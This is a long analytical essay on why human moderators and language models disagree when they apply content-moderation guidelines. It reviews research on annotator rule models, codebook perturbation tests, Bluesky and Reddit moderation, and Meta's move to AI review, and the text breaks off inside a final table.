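How a team's discussions end can also show why its members disagreed. Suppose they argue about the earlier post in which an uncle praises arson at dinner. If one of them rereads it and admits she missed the quotation marks, she made a mistake. If a colleague fetches the thread and everyone then agrees, the cause was missing information. If a colleague recalls that the team settled such cases last year, that reveals an unwritten practice. If nobody missed anything and the team simply agrees to keep quotations from now on, the guideline was indeterminate, and the opposite convention would have ended the dispute just as well.

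The agreement looks the same in all of these cases, so a team that records only the agreed label loses the evidence of why its reviewers agreed. A junior reviewer may also have given way to a senior one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept explanations anonymous to reduce such pressure. A team that discusses cases openly could ask reviewers to label the item again in private a few weeks later.

If reviewers still disagree after discussing a post, a slip or an overlooked detail probably isn't the cause. They may all lack some information they need, and Chen and Zhang cite earlier work in which deliberation failed for this reason. Otherwise, the guideline probably permits both labels, or the reviewers weigh the harms differently. To tell these two apart, the team can ask each reviewer to label the post twice, first assuming that quoted praise counts and then assuming that it doesn't. If their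 labels match under each assumption, they disagreed about what the guideline means. If their labels still differ under the same assumption, they more likely weigh the harms differently. The test is imperfect because a reviewer's values may have made one reading seem natural to her.

### Inferring each annotator's rules

Oesterling and colleagues at Apple and Harvard build *Annotator Policy Models* from an annotator's labels alone, without using stated reasons. Each model is a short set of rules that reproduces that annotator's labels as closely as possible.

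The researchers first built a vocabulary of concepts. GPT-4o listed the safety-related words and phrases in texts from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot conversations. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 concepts, putting "bullets" and "gunpowder" under "ammunition", for example. Software recorded which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. A concept such as "weaponry" means only that the text mentions weapons, so any judgement about harm has to come from the annotator.

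The researchers then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and labels a text unsafe when the weights of its concepts add up to enough. The other is a list of rules, any one of which makes a text unsafe. GPT-4o's list for BeaverTails includes the single concept "weaponry" and the combination "drug acquisition AND security". In both versions, no concept can make a text safer, so a guideline with exceptions, such as one that permits quoted threats, fits badly unless the vocabulary has a concept for threats in the poster's own voice.

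Because all the rule lists use the same concepts, the researchers can compare two annotators by finding the rules that appear in only one list. To test this, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels ("Alice") and drugs as safe in another ("Bob"). The features unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons. The method can recover a large difference between otherwise identical annotators, but differences between real reviewers are usually subtler.

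A second check tested whether the rules predict how an annotator reacts to a changed text. GPT-4o edited texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe to remove the concepts the rules relied on. The annotator's new label matched the rule model's prediction in most cases. But one edit turned instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift, which almost any annotator would call safe. Another edit only added a note that the text was fictional, and the annotator still changed its label to safe. Neither change of label reveals much about the annotator's rules. Both checks used language models as annotators, so they only indirectly support using the method on people.

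The rule lists also reproduce the annotators' labels imperfectly. For the five language models used as annotators, the lists matched 71% to 83% of the labels on new BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, while pairs of the models agreed on 80% to 90% of BeaverTails texts. A rule list can therefore match its annotator's labels less closely than another annotator does, and some differences between two lists may come only from errors in fitting the rules to the labels. On another dataset, WildGuardMix, the lists identified 48% to 62% of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe.

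### What the rules suggest about DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 123 people who rated the DICES conversations. They used a smaller vocabulary of 54 concepts, including behaviour such as "model: changing the subject". They built one rule list for each rater and another from safety experts' reference labels, and looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's list.

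Some raters had misunderstood the task, as described earlier, and judged the user's harmful message instead of the chatbot's reply. Others called a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to friendly follow-up questions, which can encourage a user to continue with a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as ambiguity in the policy, which does not specify whether deflection is enough or how to treat follow-up questions.

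The labels alone don't establish these causes. A rater who understood the task but thought a warm reply to a hateful user was itself harmful could produce much the same rules as a rater who judged the wrong turn. Clearer instructions would distinguish the two raters, because only the confused one should then withdraw the label. The comparison also treats the experts' reading of an unclear policy as the standard. When a rater's rule is missing from the experts' list, this shows only that the rater differs from the experts, and the researchers think the objection to deflection has merit.

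They also compared demographic groups, building each group's rules from its majority labels. The list for Millennials included a rule, absent from the list for older raters, about conversations that contained false claims and in which the chatbot was kind and changed the subject. In one such conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot answered warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

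To test whether such rules capture real differences, Oesterling and colleagues took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and calculated the share that only the first group's unique rules explained. This calculation leaves out how often those rules also apply to conversations the groups agreed on, so a very broad rule could score well. Some rules may also rest on very few conversations. The example for a rule unique to college-educated raters is a single exchange in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

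Oesterling and colleagues present the age difference as a difference in values. But the chatbot deflected in that conversation too, and when they compared individual raters with the experts, they treated objections to deflection as policy ambiguity. They acknowledge that the line between value differences and policy ambiguity is often blurry, and that their method reveals who disagrees about what "but not why". A policy that explicitly accepted deflection would help to tell them apart. Raters who had only been unsure what the policy required should change their labels, while raters who think deflection is harmful might change them under protest or refuse. The researchers leave such policy revisions to future work.

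## Testing whether a model follows the text it is given

An evaluator can only guess at the causes of existing labels and reasons. If she suspects a competence gap, she can test for it by changing the guideline. She makes a change whose correct effect on the labels she knows, then checks whether the model's labels change to match.

The two opposite sentences about quotations can test a model as well as expose an unwritten practice among reviewers. The model should keep the post about the burned depot when told to keep attributed quotations, and remove it when told to remove them. A model that removes the post both times is applying the idea of praise it already had. The evaluator can run this test without deciding what the original rule meant.

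She also needs changes that should have no effect, such as listing the rules in a different order, because a model that changed its labels at the slightest alteration would pass many of the tests in which the labels should change. Tests with no-effect changes are not enough on their own, since a model that ignored the guideline completely would pass all of them.

### Seven tests for a codebook

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) presents seven tests for models that label political texts according to a codebook. It uses the word "protest" to illustrate the danger of ignoring the codebook's definitions. One project that counts crowds in the United States treats rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will label such a rally the same way for both, and so misapply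 one of the codebooks.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, which has 12 categories such as riot and assassination. Three basic tests check whether a model answers only with labels from the codebook, names the right category for a definition copied word for word, and correctly labels the codebook's own examples. Three of the models did well on these, and the researchers dropped the fourth, OLMo, from later tests. In the next test, they listed the categories in reverse or random order. The order should not affect the labels, but every model changed some of them.

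The remaining tests required documents that people had already labelled. In one, the researchers added a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. They tested the model on every combination of the original and altered codebook and document. It should have dropped the category only when both the note and the sentence were present. In another test, they replaced the category names with placeholders such as LABEL_1. In the last, they shuffled the names among the definitions, so that the definition of a riot might carry the name of another category. A model that follows the definitions should still give the name now attached to the definition that fits the document.

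Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models tested, did poorly on the elephant test and worse than usual with placeholders and shuffled names. Some of the elephant failures are probably ordinary mistakes, because a model had to get all four combinations right. Even on unaltered documents, the models' F1 scores (from 0 to 1, lowered by missed cases and false alarms) were only 0.53 and 0.57.

Mistral's individual answers support the same conclusion, however. It chose a welfare label for a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding, although the codebook's welfare category excludes education. It also called a demonstration a rally, apparently because the text contained that word. In one comparison, it scored higher when given only the category names than when given names and definitions. Halterman and Keith read a sample of its answers from three codebooks and attributed between 26% and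 50% of them to mistakes of meaning or reasoning, and another 4% to 10% to wrong human labels.

### Whether later models still fail

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the tests, but again on small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The codebook has 15 categories for what one political actor does to another. For example, a prisoner's hunger strike counts as a threat when he announces it, a protest when he stages it, and yielding when he ends it after negotiations.

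The models did use the codebook. Their average F1 was 0.457 when they had only the category names and 0.633 when they also had definitions, examples and rules for confusing cases. But when the researchers reversed the order of the entries in this fuller codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed, while accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625. On the 312 news texts in this test, each model changed about 66 labels on average and gained about two correct ones, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed how many labels changed.

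With shuffled names, F1 fell to 0.081 for the fuller codebook, about what a model would score by guessing. The researchers warn that their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models received contradictory directions. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore definitions. In the placeholder test, the models scored 0.519 with the fuller codebook, but only 0.152 with examples that came without full definitions. They evidently can work from definitions, at least when no familiar name conflicts with them.

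An older system, whose designers had turned the codebook into short statements and a decision tree by hand, scored 0.824 on the same task. The codebook must therefore settle many cases that the language models got wrong, which points to a competence gap. However, He and colleagues did not test human coders on the altered codebooks, and people might also make mistakes if they had to write "mobilize" whenever they saw a protest.

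Neither study tested a large commercial model, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would still fail these tests. Those models may be less sensitive to order, as the 2026 models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* were. But that experiment didn't test whether a model gives up its own idea of a category when the text defines it differently.

### One text under three criteria

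*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) came closer to that question by testing two larger commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two open ones. Each model judged the same text under three criteria, one at a time. The appearance criterion counts a text as unsafe if its offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. The intention criterion counts it as unsafe if the author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, and the demonstration criterion if it contains practical guidance for such behaviour. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it asks for guidance without giving any.

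Existing datasets don't have separate labels for these criteria, so the researchers derived them. GPT-4.1, which did not see the criteria, scored every text from 0 to 10 on six features: sensitive words, harmful themes, the author's approval, step-by-step methods, vivid detail, and the author's distance from the subject (as in criticism or neutral reporting). Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels.

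| Criterion | A text is unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Appearance | sensitive words > 2 |
| Intention | harmful themes > 3, approval > 3, and approval − distance > 2 |
| Demonstration | harmful themes > 3, and either methods > 4 or vivid detail > 4 |

To check these labels, five annotators with a research background in language processing judged 200 texts, many of them chosen because the verdict depended on which criterion was applied. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% of texts for appearance, 71% for intention and 83% for demonstration. The majority's verdict matched the derived label 82%, 84% and 98% of the time, respectively. These match rates exclude texts on which the annotators tied or most were uncertain, so they probably overstate the labels' accuracy.

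The main measure is the share of texts that a model labels correctly under both of two criteria. When intention and demonstration called for different labels, GPT-5.2 got both right for 17% to 53% of texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 7% to 47%. Guessing each label by coin toss would give 25%. GPT-5.2 did better when appearance and intention called for different labels, at 41% to 78%. Its worst result, 17%, came on a dataset of chatbot conversations where it had matched the original, undivided labels 91% of the time. Stricter and looser thresholds produced much the same pattern.

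Some of these failures are clearly the model's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B called the question about killing unsafe under the demonstration criterion, although its prompt defined content that only requests guidance as safe. In other cases, the model may have followed its instructions. One commenter asks why Canada would want more Somali immigrants, and the comment's derived label is unsafe for intention. But the models had to judge whether the author endorses or encourages "real-world sensitive behaviours", and it is hard to say which behaviour the comment encourages. Even with longer guidelines that included worked examples, the annotators disagreed on 29% of comparisons for this criterion.

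The demonstration results are better evidence of a competence gap, because a majority of the annotators almost always agreed with the derived labels. Under this criterion alone, GPT-5.2 was 63% accurate on the chatbot conversations, and most of its errors came from calling safe texts unsafe. It seems to have reacted to the subject of a request, although the criterion concerned only the help that the text gave.

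### Written rules and past decisions on Bluesky

Platform policies are much longer than these criteria. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested vision-language models, which read both text and images, on the policy of the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers independently labelled each of 4,000 posts, and a third resolved disagreements. The models received either written instructions or examples of past decisions.

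The full instructions consisted of label descriptions, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules, about 3,000 words in all. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers assembled the detailed rules with a language model's help, mainly from the documentation of the image classifier that Bluesky's automated system uses. In the other condition, the models received the label descriptions, ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, and ten safe posts. This table gives the F1 scores on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The examples used for each label were typical ones, which worked best.

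| Model | Written instructions | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. The two kinds of guidance worked about equally well for the best models, but examples were much more expensive, and Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly with them. The researchers had judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so one or two posts could account for the smaller differences in the table. The examples were Bluesky's past decisions, but the reference labels came from the researchers, who judged about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be safe. A model that learned to decide as Bluesky does would therefore lose points where the two disagreed.

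Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their labels closer to the researchers', which suggests that the models used the text, including its exceptions, to some extent. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that Meta had trained on its own list of harms, was harder to redirect. Replacing that list with Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on the random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general-purpose model from which Meta built it scored 0.44 with the same policy.

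### Clauses cited in a disagreement

Majumdar and colleagues also asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to quote the clauses that supported each of their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. The models never cited about 40% of the policy's 177 rules. They cited rules with similar frequencies when they gave a post the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82), but less similar frequencies when their labels differed (0.58). When they disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to quote the exceptions for harsh but substantive criticism and for crude language that isn't aimed at anybody.

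This pattern was nearly inevitable because the models chose their clauses after their labels, and models that allowed a post were instructed to quote the text that explained why. The citations are weak evidence of why Qwen was more lenient, but they show that the policy contains a clause for each side to quote, and a person can judge which clause fits the post.

Two of the researchers made that judgement independently for every disagreement between the models. They chose first which model had made the better decision and then which had better support from the policy, and could answer Gemma, Qwen, both or neither. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for support, compared with 0.81 for the team's original labels. Where Gemma had called a post sexually suggestive and Qwen had called it pornographic, they preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases and its support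 in 79%. In the disputes about rudeness, they agreed on which model had better support in 60% of cases but on which had made the better decision in only 40%. Overall, they preferred Gemma's support in 51% of disagreements.

The two kinds of dispute probably have different causes. The policy distinguishes suggestive from explicit images in some detail, so the 89% preference against Qwen suggests that it misapplied the policy. The policy seems not to settle the disputes over rude posts, because even people who had studied it closely could not agree on which model was right. Those people may also have weighed the harm of an insult differently.

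After a trial on 100 posts, the researchers wrote down their own decision rules for borderline cases, such as artistic nudity and political criticism, but did not give them to the models. Some of what the study counts as model error may only be the result of not having these rules.

### Rewording for people and models

All these tests assume that a competent reader would pass them. Researchers can check this by making the same changes to text they give to people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, using short instructions for tasks such as rating how offensive a text is. They expected some changes to make no difference to people, such as using a synonym, making a typing error or reversing a list of labels, but expected others to matter, such as giving new definitions, using a different set of labels or adding the words "Respond fast!".

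Five open models answered each item 100 times under every version. For two of the four tasks, ten people recruited online answered each of ten versions, on about a tenth of the items. The distribution of answers shifted for both people and models when the set of labels or its format changed. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people's answers less than the models' answers.

The shift that people and models shared isn't necessarily a weakness, because changing the scale changes the question. But the order of the labels doesn't change what an instruction means, so sensitivity to it is a fault in the model. The size of the gap is harder to judge. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, two groups of ten who read identical instructions will differ by at least two votes about half the time. The researchers also chose some of the versions for the human study because the models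 had reacted strongly to them. And the annotators gave their own opinions of a text, so trained reviewers applying a policy may be steadier.

### Why a label changes under rewording

Suppose a model removes a post whenever it puts the chance of a violation above 50%, and a harmless rewording moves its estimate by up to five points. A post at 95% will still be removed, but a post at 52% may not be. Rewording therefore identifies posts near the model's own threshold.

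A model can put an item near 50% because the guideline leaves the item open, or because the model fails to interpret an item that the guideline settles. For example, a model that lacks information about how old English pupils are in Year 11 might put the earlier post about the girl who finished Year 11 early at 52%. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, changing the prompt affected labels more on texts that had divided their coders. Either explanation would produce that result.

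When a model changes its labels after someone rewords a guideline, reviewers who know the subject can help show whether the text is indeterminate or the model has a competence gap. If the reviewers' labels also change, the text is probably indeterminate. If they keep the same labels and agree with one another, the model probably has a competence gap, although the reviewers could also be relying on a shared unwritten practice. A model whose labels stay the same is not necessarily following the text. If it has a fixed idea of praise, it will give the same label under every rewording, and may keep giving it after someone adds an exception that should change it.

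The evaluator can also add a sentence to the guidelines that decides the unstable case. If the model's label still changes under rewording, the model is at fault. If the label stops changing, she still needs competent readers to judge whether the original text left the case open, because an added sentence can also end disagreements that weren't caused by a gap in the text.

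## Unwritten practice in working moderation teams

Human reviewers rarely work from the written guidelines alone. They also learn from colleagues, trainers and past decisions which cases their team considers settled. A model given only the written guidelines may therefore disagree with them even if it interprets the text perfectly.

### What moderators learn on the job

Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, describes the guidance that contractors in Phoenix, Arizona, used when they moderated Facebook. Besides the public rules, they had a longer internal version and a document called "Known Questions" for difficult cases. Facebook also sent them new guidance almost every day. During events such as a mass shooting, the moderators discussed among themselves whether an image was too graphic to stay up. Sometimes they agreed on an answer that Facebook did not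 want, and managers walked around the office to correct them.

Only the agreements moderators made among themselves were unwritten. A model could have read everything else, but an evaluator who gave it just the public rules would have withheld most of what the reviewers knew. For example, under leaked Facebook training documents that the Guardian published in 2017, moderators had to delete "Someone shoot Trump" because heads of state had special protection, but could leave up many other violent remarks that did not seem to be credible threats. A model that knew only a general rule against threats could not have worked out this distinction. Giving it the internal documents would end that kind of disagreement.

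Shagun Jhaver and colleagues found in 2019 that volunteer moderators on Reddit applied seemingly clear rules differently depending on a user's history and apparent intent and on the dynamics of the community. Under a rule against personal attacks, for instance, a moderator might allow an insult between two longtime members but remove the same insult from a newcomer with three warnings.

Training can also change reviewers' threshold for a violation while the rule stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta attributes this to improved reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples behind the estimate. Reviewers may have caught violations they used to miss, or they may have learned a stricter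 threshold. In either case, the same model would score differently against labels from before and after the training.

### Policies as prompts

In the past, platforms automated moderation by training a classifier on thousands of posts that people had labelled. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, in which a platform puts its policy into a language model's instructions and asks the model to judge each post. The platform can change its rules by editing a sentence instead of relabelling a dataset.

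The older method of training a classifier on annotators' labels could pass on unwritten practice without anyone noticing. If annotators had agreed to keep violent song lyrics, the classifier learned to keep them too, even if the policy didn't mention lyrics. A prompted model relies only on its instructions and its general training. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, add that annotators used to test draft policies on hypothetical and borderline cases and settle ambiguities through discussion. The results of those discussions now have to go into the prompt.

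Developers usually can't tell directly whether a prompt conveys a policy's intent, so they compare the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgements. If the humans follow an unwritten practice and the model doesn't, the comparison counts the difference as a model error. A developer who sees the model removing lyrics may add an exception for them, which at least puts the practice in writing. But she may instead try different wordings until the model's decisions match the human ones, without asking whether the platform wants the practice.

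*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), a short position paper with no experiment, argues against relying on this method alone. Its main argument concerns self-governing communities, where volunteers write the rules, apply them and revise them based on what they see. If a model applies the rules instead, the volunteers lose the expertise they gained from applying them and later revise them less well. A community might also start wording its rules to suit what the model interprets correctly.

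According to this argument, the volunteers could lose touch with how their community talks even if the model labelled every post correctly. A researcher could test this prediction by comparing moderators in communities that had and had not adopted such a model, to see whether they still agreed with one another about new kinds of post after a year.

Neumann and colleagues also argue that models rely on past language, while the meanings of words change. A moderator can add a new insult to the prompt, but noticing it takes what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. Their technical objection is that a community's prompt ranks below the instructions of the company that developed the model, so a rule that looks firm is one instruction among several. A moderator who sees the model ignore a rule may not know whether it misread the rule or followed a higher-ranked instruction.

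### Disputed decisions on Reddit

Reddit consists of topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of logs from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. The logs end in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They record about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots, on 3.7 million comments. A case counts as disputed, or part of the "gray area", if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it.

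Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven was disputed, but their figure, 13.54%, is a share of actions (578,251 of 4,272,178). Each disputed case includes at least two actions, so there were at most about 289,000 disputed cases, or 8% of the comments.

Few of these disputes were between people. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. Only 7.8% began and ended with a person, at most about 22,500 cases, or 0.6% of all comments. Alipour and colleagues state that 54% of disputes involved only human moderators, which is incompatible with these figures. The 54% is probably the share of actions in disputed cases that people took.

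The logs contain an average of only 1.15 actions per comment, so a single person or bot usually decided alone. The 0.6% therefore doesn't mean that moderators nearly always agree. A disagreement enters the logs only if a second moderator overturns the first decision. The logs omit disagreement from moderators who never saw the comment, as well as arguments in private channels.

Many of the bots' removals came from crude keyword filters. One bot removed a comment by a user who jokingly called himself a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". We can learn little from these mistakes about language models that read whole sentences. Other disputes may not have been disagreements. One bot announced that it was filtering every comment by default to avoid action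 by Reddit's own enforcement staff, so any comment a moderator approved in that community would count as disputed.

### Trolling, seniority and the rules alone

Moderators or bots had recorded a usable reason for about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one subreddit move into another to disrupt its discussions) were also more common among disputes. Cases involving formatting rules or spam were mostly undisputed. Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes tend to arise where a moderator has to judge a user's intent or needs more context, which fits the earlier finding that moderators consider a user's history.

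In 11,587 cases where one moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had also served longer, by 51 days on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. Newer moderators might not yet know the team's practice, but they might also make more slips, or senior moderators might have more authority. The logs cannot separate these explanations, since Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct one. The gap is also small, given that the moderators' start dates range over 13 years.

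The study then tested whether a comment's text was enough to predict the moderators' final decision. Alipour and colleagues trained a model on past decisions and calculated, for each comment,

log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the text) − log₂(probability of that decision without the text)

If moderators remove half of all comments, and reading a comment raises the model's probability for the actual decision from 50% to 80%, the score is about 0.68. If reading it lowers the probability to 25%, the score is −1. Comments that people disagreed about scored lower than undisputed ones. Comments that a bot removed and a person restored scored higher, so they were comparatively easy to predict.

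Alipour and colleagues take this as proof that disputes between people are intrinsically difficult, and suggest that more capable models may not be enough. That conclusion is too strong, because the model saw only the comment, while a moderator could also read the thread and look up the user. Decisions that rest on this extra information, or on a practice the model has not learned, will look unpredictable even if they were easy for the moderator.

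In a separate test, six language models received a subreddit's name, description and rules together with a comment, and chose whether to approve or remove the comment. Llama 70B did best overall. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels, was 0.61 on comments that people had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on those they had disputed with one another. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both labels were equally common.

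The 0.61 is the more interesting figure for finding unwritten practice. No moderator had overturned these decisions, yet a model given the rules often reached a different one. That could mean the moderators relied on something the rules leave out, but there are simpler explanations. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs only because a moderator had acted on the whole thread, and any of these in the test could not be judged from their own text. A decision may also be undisputed because nobody checked it. Alipour and colleagues cite earlier work in which models detected violations with high accuracy when given a subreddit's rules.

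One result counts slightly against unwritten practice as an explanation for the disagreement. If senior moderators relied on practice while new ones kept to the written rules, an AI model that has only the rules should agree more with the new ones. But it agreed somewhat more with experienced moderators in the disputed cases. In the study's statistical model, an increase of two standard deviations in experience raises the chance of agreement from about 53% to 56%. The effect is small and could arise because newcomers make more mistakes.

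The subreddit affected agreement between model and moderator about as much as the clarity of the text did. In otherwise similar disputed cases, Llama 70B had a 46% chance of matching the moderator in a subreddit one standard deviation below the average and a 60% chance in one that was one standard deviation above it. Different local practices could explain the difference, but so could rules that are clearer in some communities than in others.

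### Comparing insiders with outsiders

When a team relies on unwritten practice, its reviewers agree with one another, but equally competent outsiders who have only the team's guideline do not reach the same answer. The outsiders may split, or they may agree on a different label. Both signs are needed to identify unwritten practice, because a team's reviewers also agree when the guideline is clear, and outsiders also split when the guideline is open to interpretation and nobody has settled how to read it.

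To look for the pattern, an evaluator could take posts that the team has never discussed and have three groups label them independently.

| Who labels | Unwritten practice | Open text, no practice | Clear text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Agree | Split | Agree |
| Outsiders with the text | Split, or agree on another label | Split | Give the insiders' label |
| Outsiders with the text and past cases | Give the insiders' label | Still split | Give the insiders' label |

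All three groups need to see the same thread and user history, because differences in what they see could produce the same pattern. The outsiders should be experienced moderators from another organisation, since the crowd workers in Nakamura and colleagues' study disagreed even about easy texts. The past cases must not include the posts being tested.

Suppose that insiders match their colleagues' majority label on 94% of posts, outsiders given the written guidelines match it on 72%, and outsiders also given past cases match it on 90%. The past cases then close 18 points of the 22-point gap. The other four points might come from unwritten practice that the cases don't convey, or from a skill the outsiders lack, such as recognising local slang.

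Some of the 18 points may not come from unwritten practice either. Examples can also help people understand a rule that was already clear, as a worked problem helps a student with a formula. To check this, the evaluator could adapt the test with two opposite sentences and give another group of outsiders the same past cases with the labels reversed. This group should accept the reversed labels as precedents only if the guideline left the question open.

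Researchers have carried out parts of this comparison. Nakamura and colleagues kept their coders from discussing hard cases, so the coders worked as outsiders with only the text. Majumdar and colleagues compared written instructions with past decisions, but did not measure which brought the models closer to Bluesky's own moderators. Chen and Zhang came closer to the full comparison in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). They compared written rules with precedents as guidance for both people and language models, and found that precedents brought decisions closer to the group's own judgements in most of the groups they studied. A complete test would also have several insiders label every post independently, to establish that they had a settled practice.

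Some platforms could collect those insider labels during ordinary work. Alipour and colleagues recommend systems that send ambiguous cases to several moderators. If the moderators voted before seeing one another's decisions, the votes would show which questions the team had settled. An evaluator could then give the same posts to a model that had only the rules, and look for posts where the moderators all agreed and the model disagreed with them.

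### What Meta counts as a mistake

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing much of its human review with language models. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that models had taken over half of all review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The change is reportedly worth billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason.

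Meta's claims for these systems have become more specific. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Connecticut Public, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company said language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas". Meta (2026) announced in March that in early tests the systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It planned to rely less on outside contractors and said that its Community Standards, the public rules, would not change. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a later statement to the Guardian that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

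Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI moderation systems misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who told the Financial Times that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies. The reports contain no error counts from the employees. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the employees' colleagues are losing their jobs and Meta wants its systems to succeed.

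Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 75 in English and 25 in other languages, while the models make 45 in English and 42 in other languages. The models then make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 68% more outside English, where employees say the problems are worst.

The statement also doesn't define a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that before deployment the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", and that the model must meet accuracy benchmarks, which the page doesn't specify. If the same method produced the 13%, a mistake is a decision that senior reviewers wouldn't have made. Those reviewers presumably know the Community Standards well, but they also know the company's unwritten practice better than a new contractor does.

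The models may have learned that practice too. Both heise online and The Decoder report that Meta trained them on reviewers' past decisions, including, according to heise online, decisions on appeals. A model trained this way has more to go on than the published rules. It could outperform the contractors because it applies those rules more carefully, or because it has absorbed more of the senior reviewers' habits, including any that conflict with the rules. Meta might be content either way, but a user who has only the published rules would not be.

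Training on past decisions also makes an unwritten practice harder to find. Once the model has learned to keep quotations when the poster names the speaker, it no longer disagrees with the senior reviewers about them. Meta could recover these disagreements by giving only the written policy to a copy of the model without that training. If the copy disagrees with senior reviewers about a post and the trained model agrees with them, the reviewers may be following an unwritten practice. The copy will have misunderstood some of these posts, so experienced outsiders would need to read them.

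The other published measure of mistakes is also inconclusive. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide figure that the company calls enforcement precision. Of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, Meta removed less than 0.1% incorrectly. If the total were 200 billion, that could still mean nearly 200 million mistaken removals. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which a user whose post was removed would want to know. Meta also plans to use AI tools to measure the prevalence of violating content, so models may soon help produce the figures people use to judge automated moderation.

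In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to publish its test results and offered to assess the systems independently. To interpret the 13% figure, readers would need to know which labels Meta treated as correct and how often its experienced reviewers disagreed with one another. If contractors err on 10% of posts and models on 8.7%, the models make 13% fewer errors, but the difference is 1.3 posts in every hundred, and two equally careful senior reviewers could easily differ by more than that.

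## Applying the tests together to one batch of disagreements

Each test can rule out one or two causes of a disagreement, so to find out how many disagreements a drafter could remove, an evaluator has to run several tests on the same posts. The table lists the result to expect from each cause. The outsiders are again experienced moderators from another organisation, and they need to know the subject well enough to settle hard posts that have one right answer.

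| Cause | Model also gets the thread | Reviewer labels the post again | Outsiders read only the guideline | Outsiders also read past cases | Would redrafting help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal inputs | Model gives the reviewer's label | Keeps her label | Give the reviewer's label | Give the reviewer's label | No |
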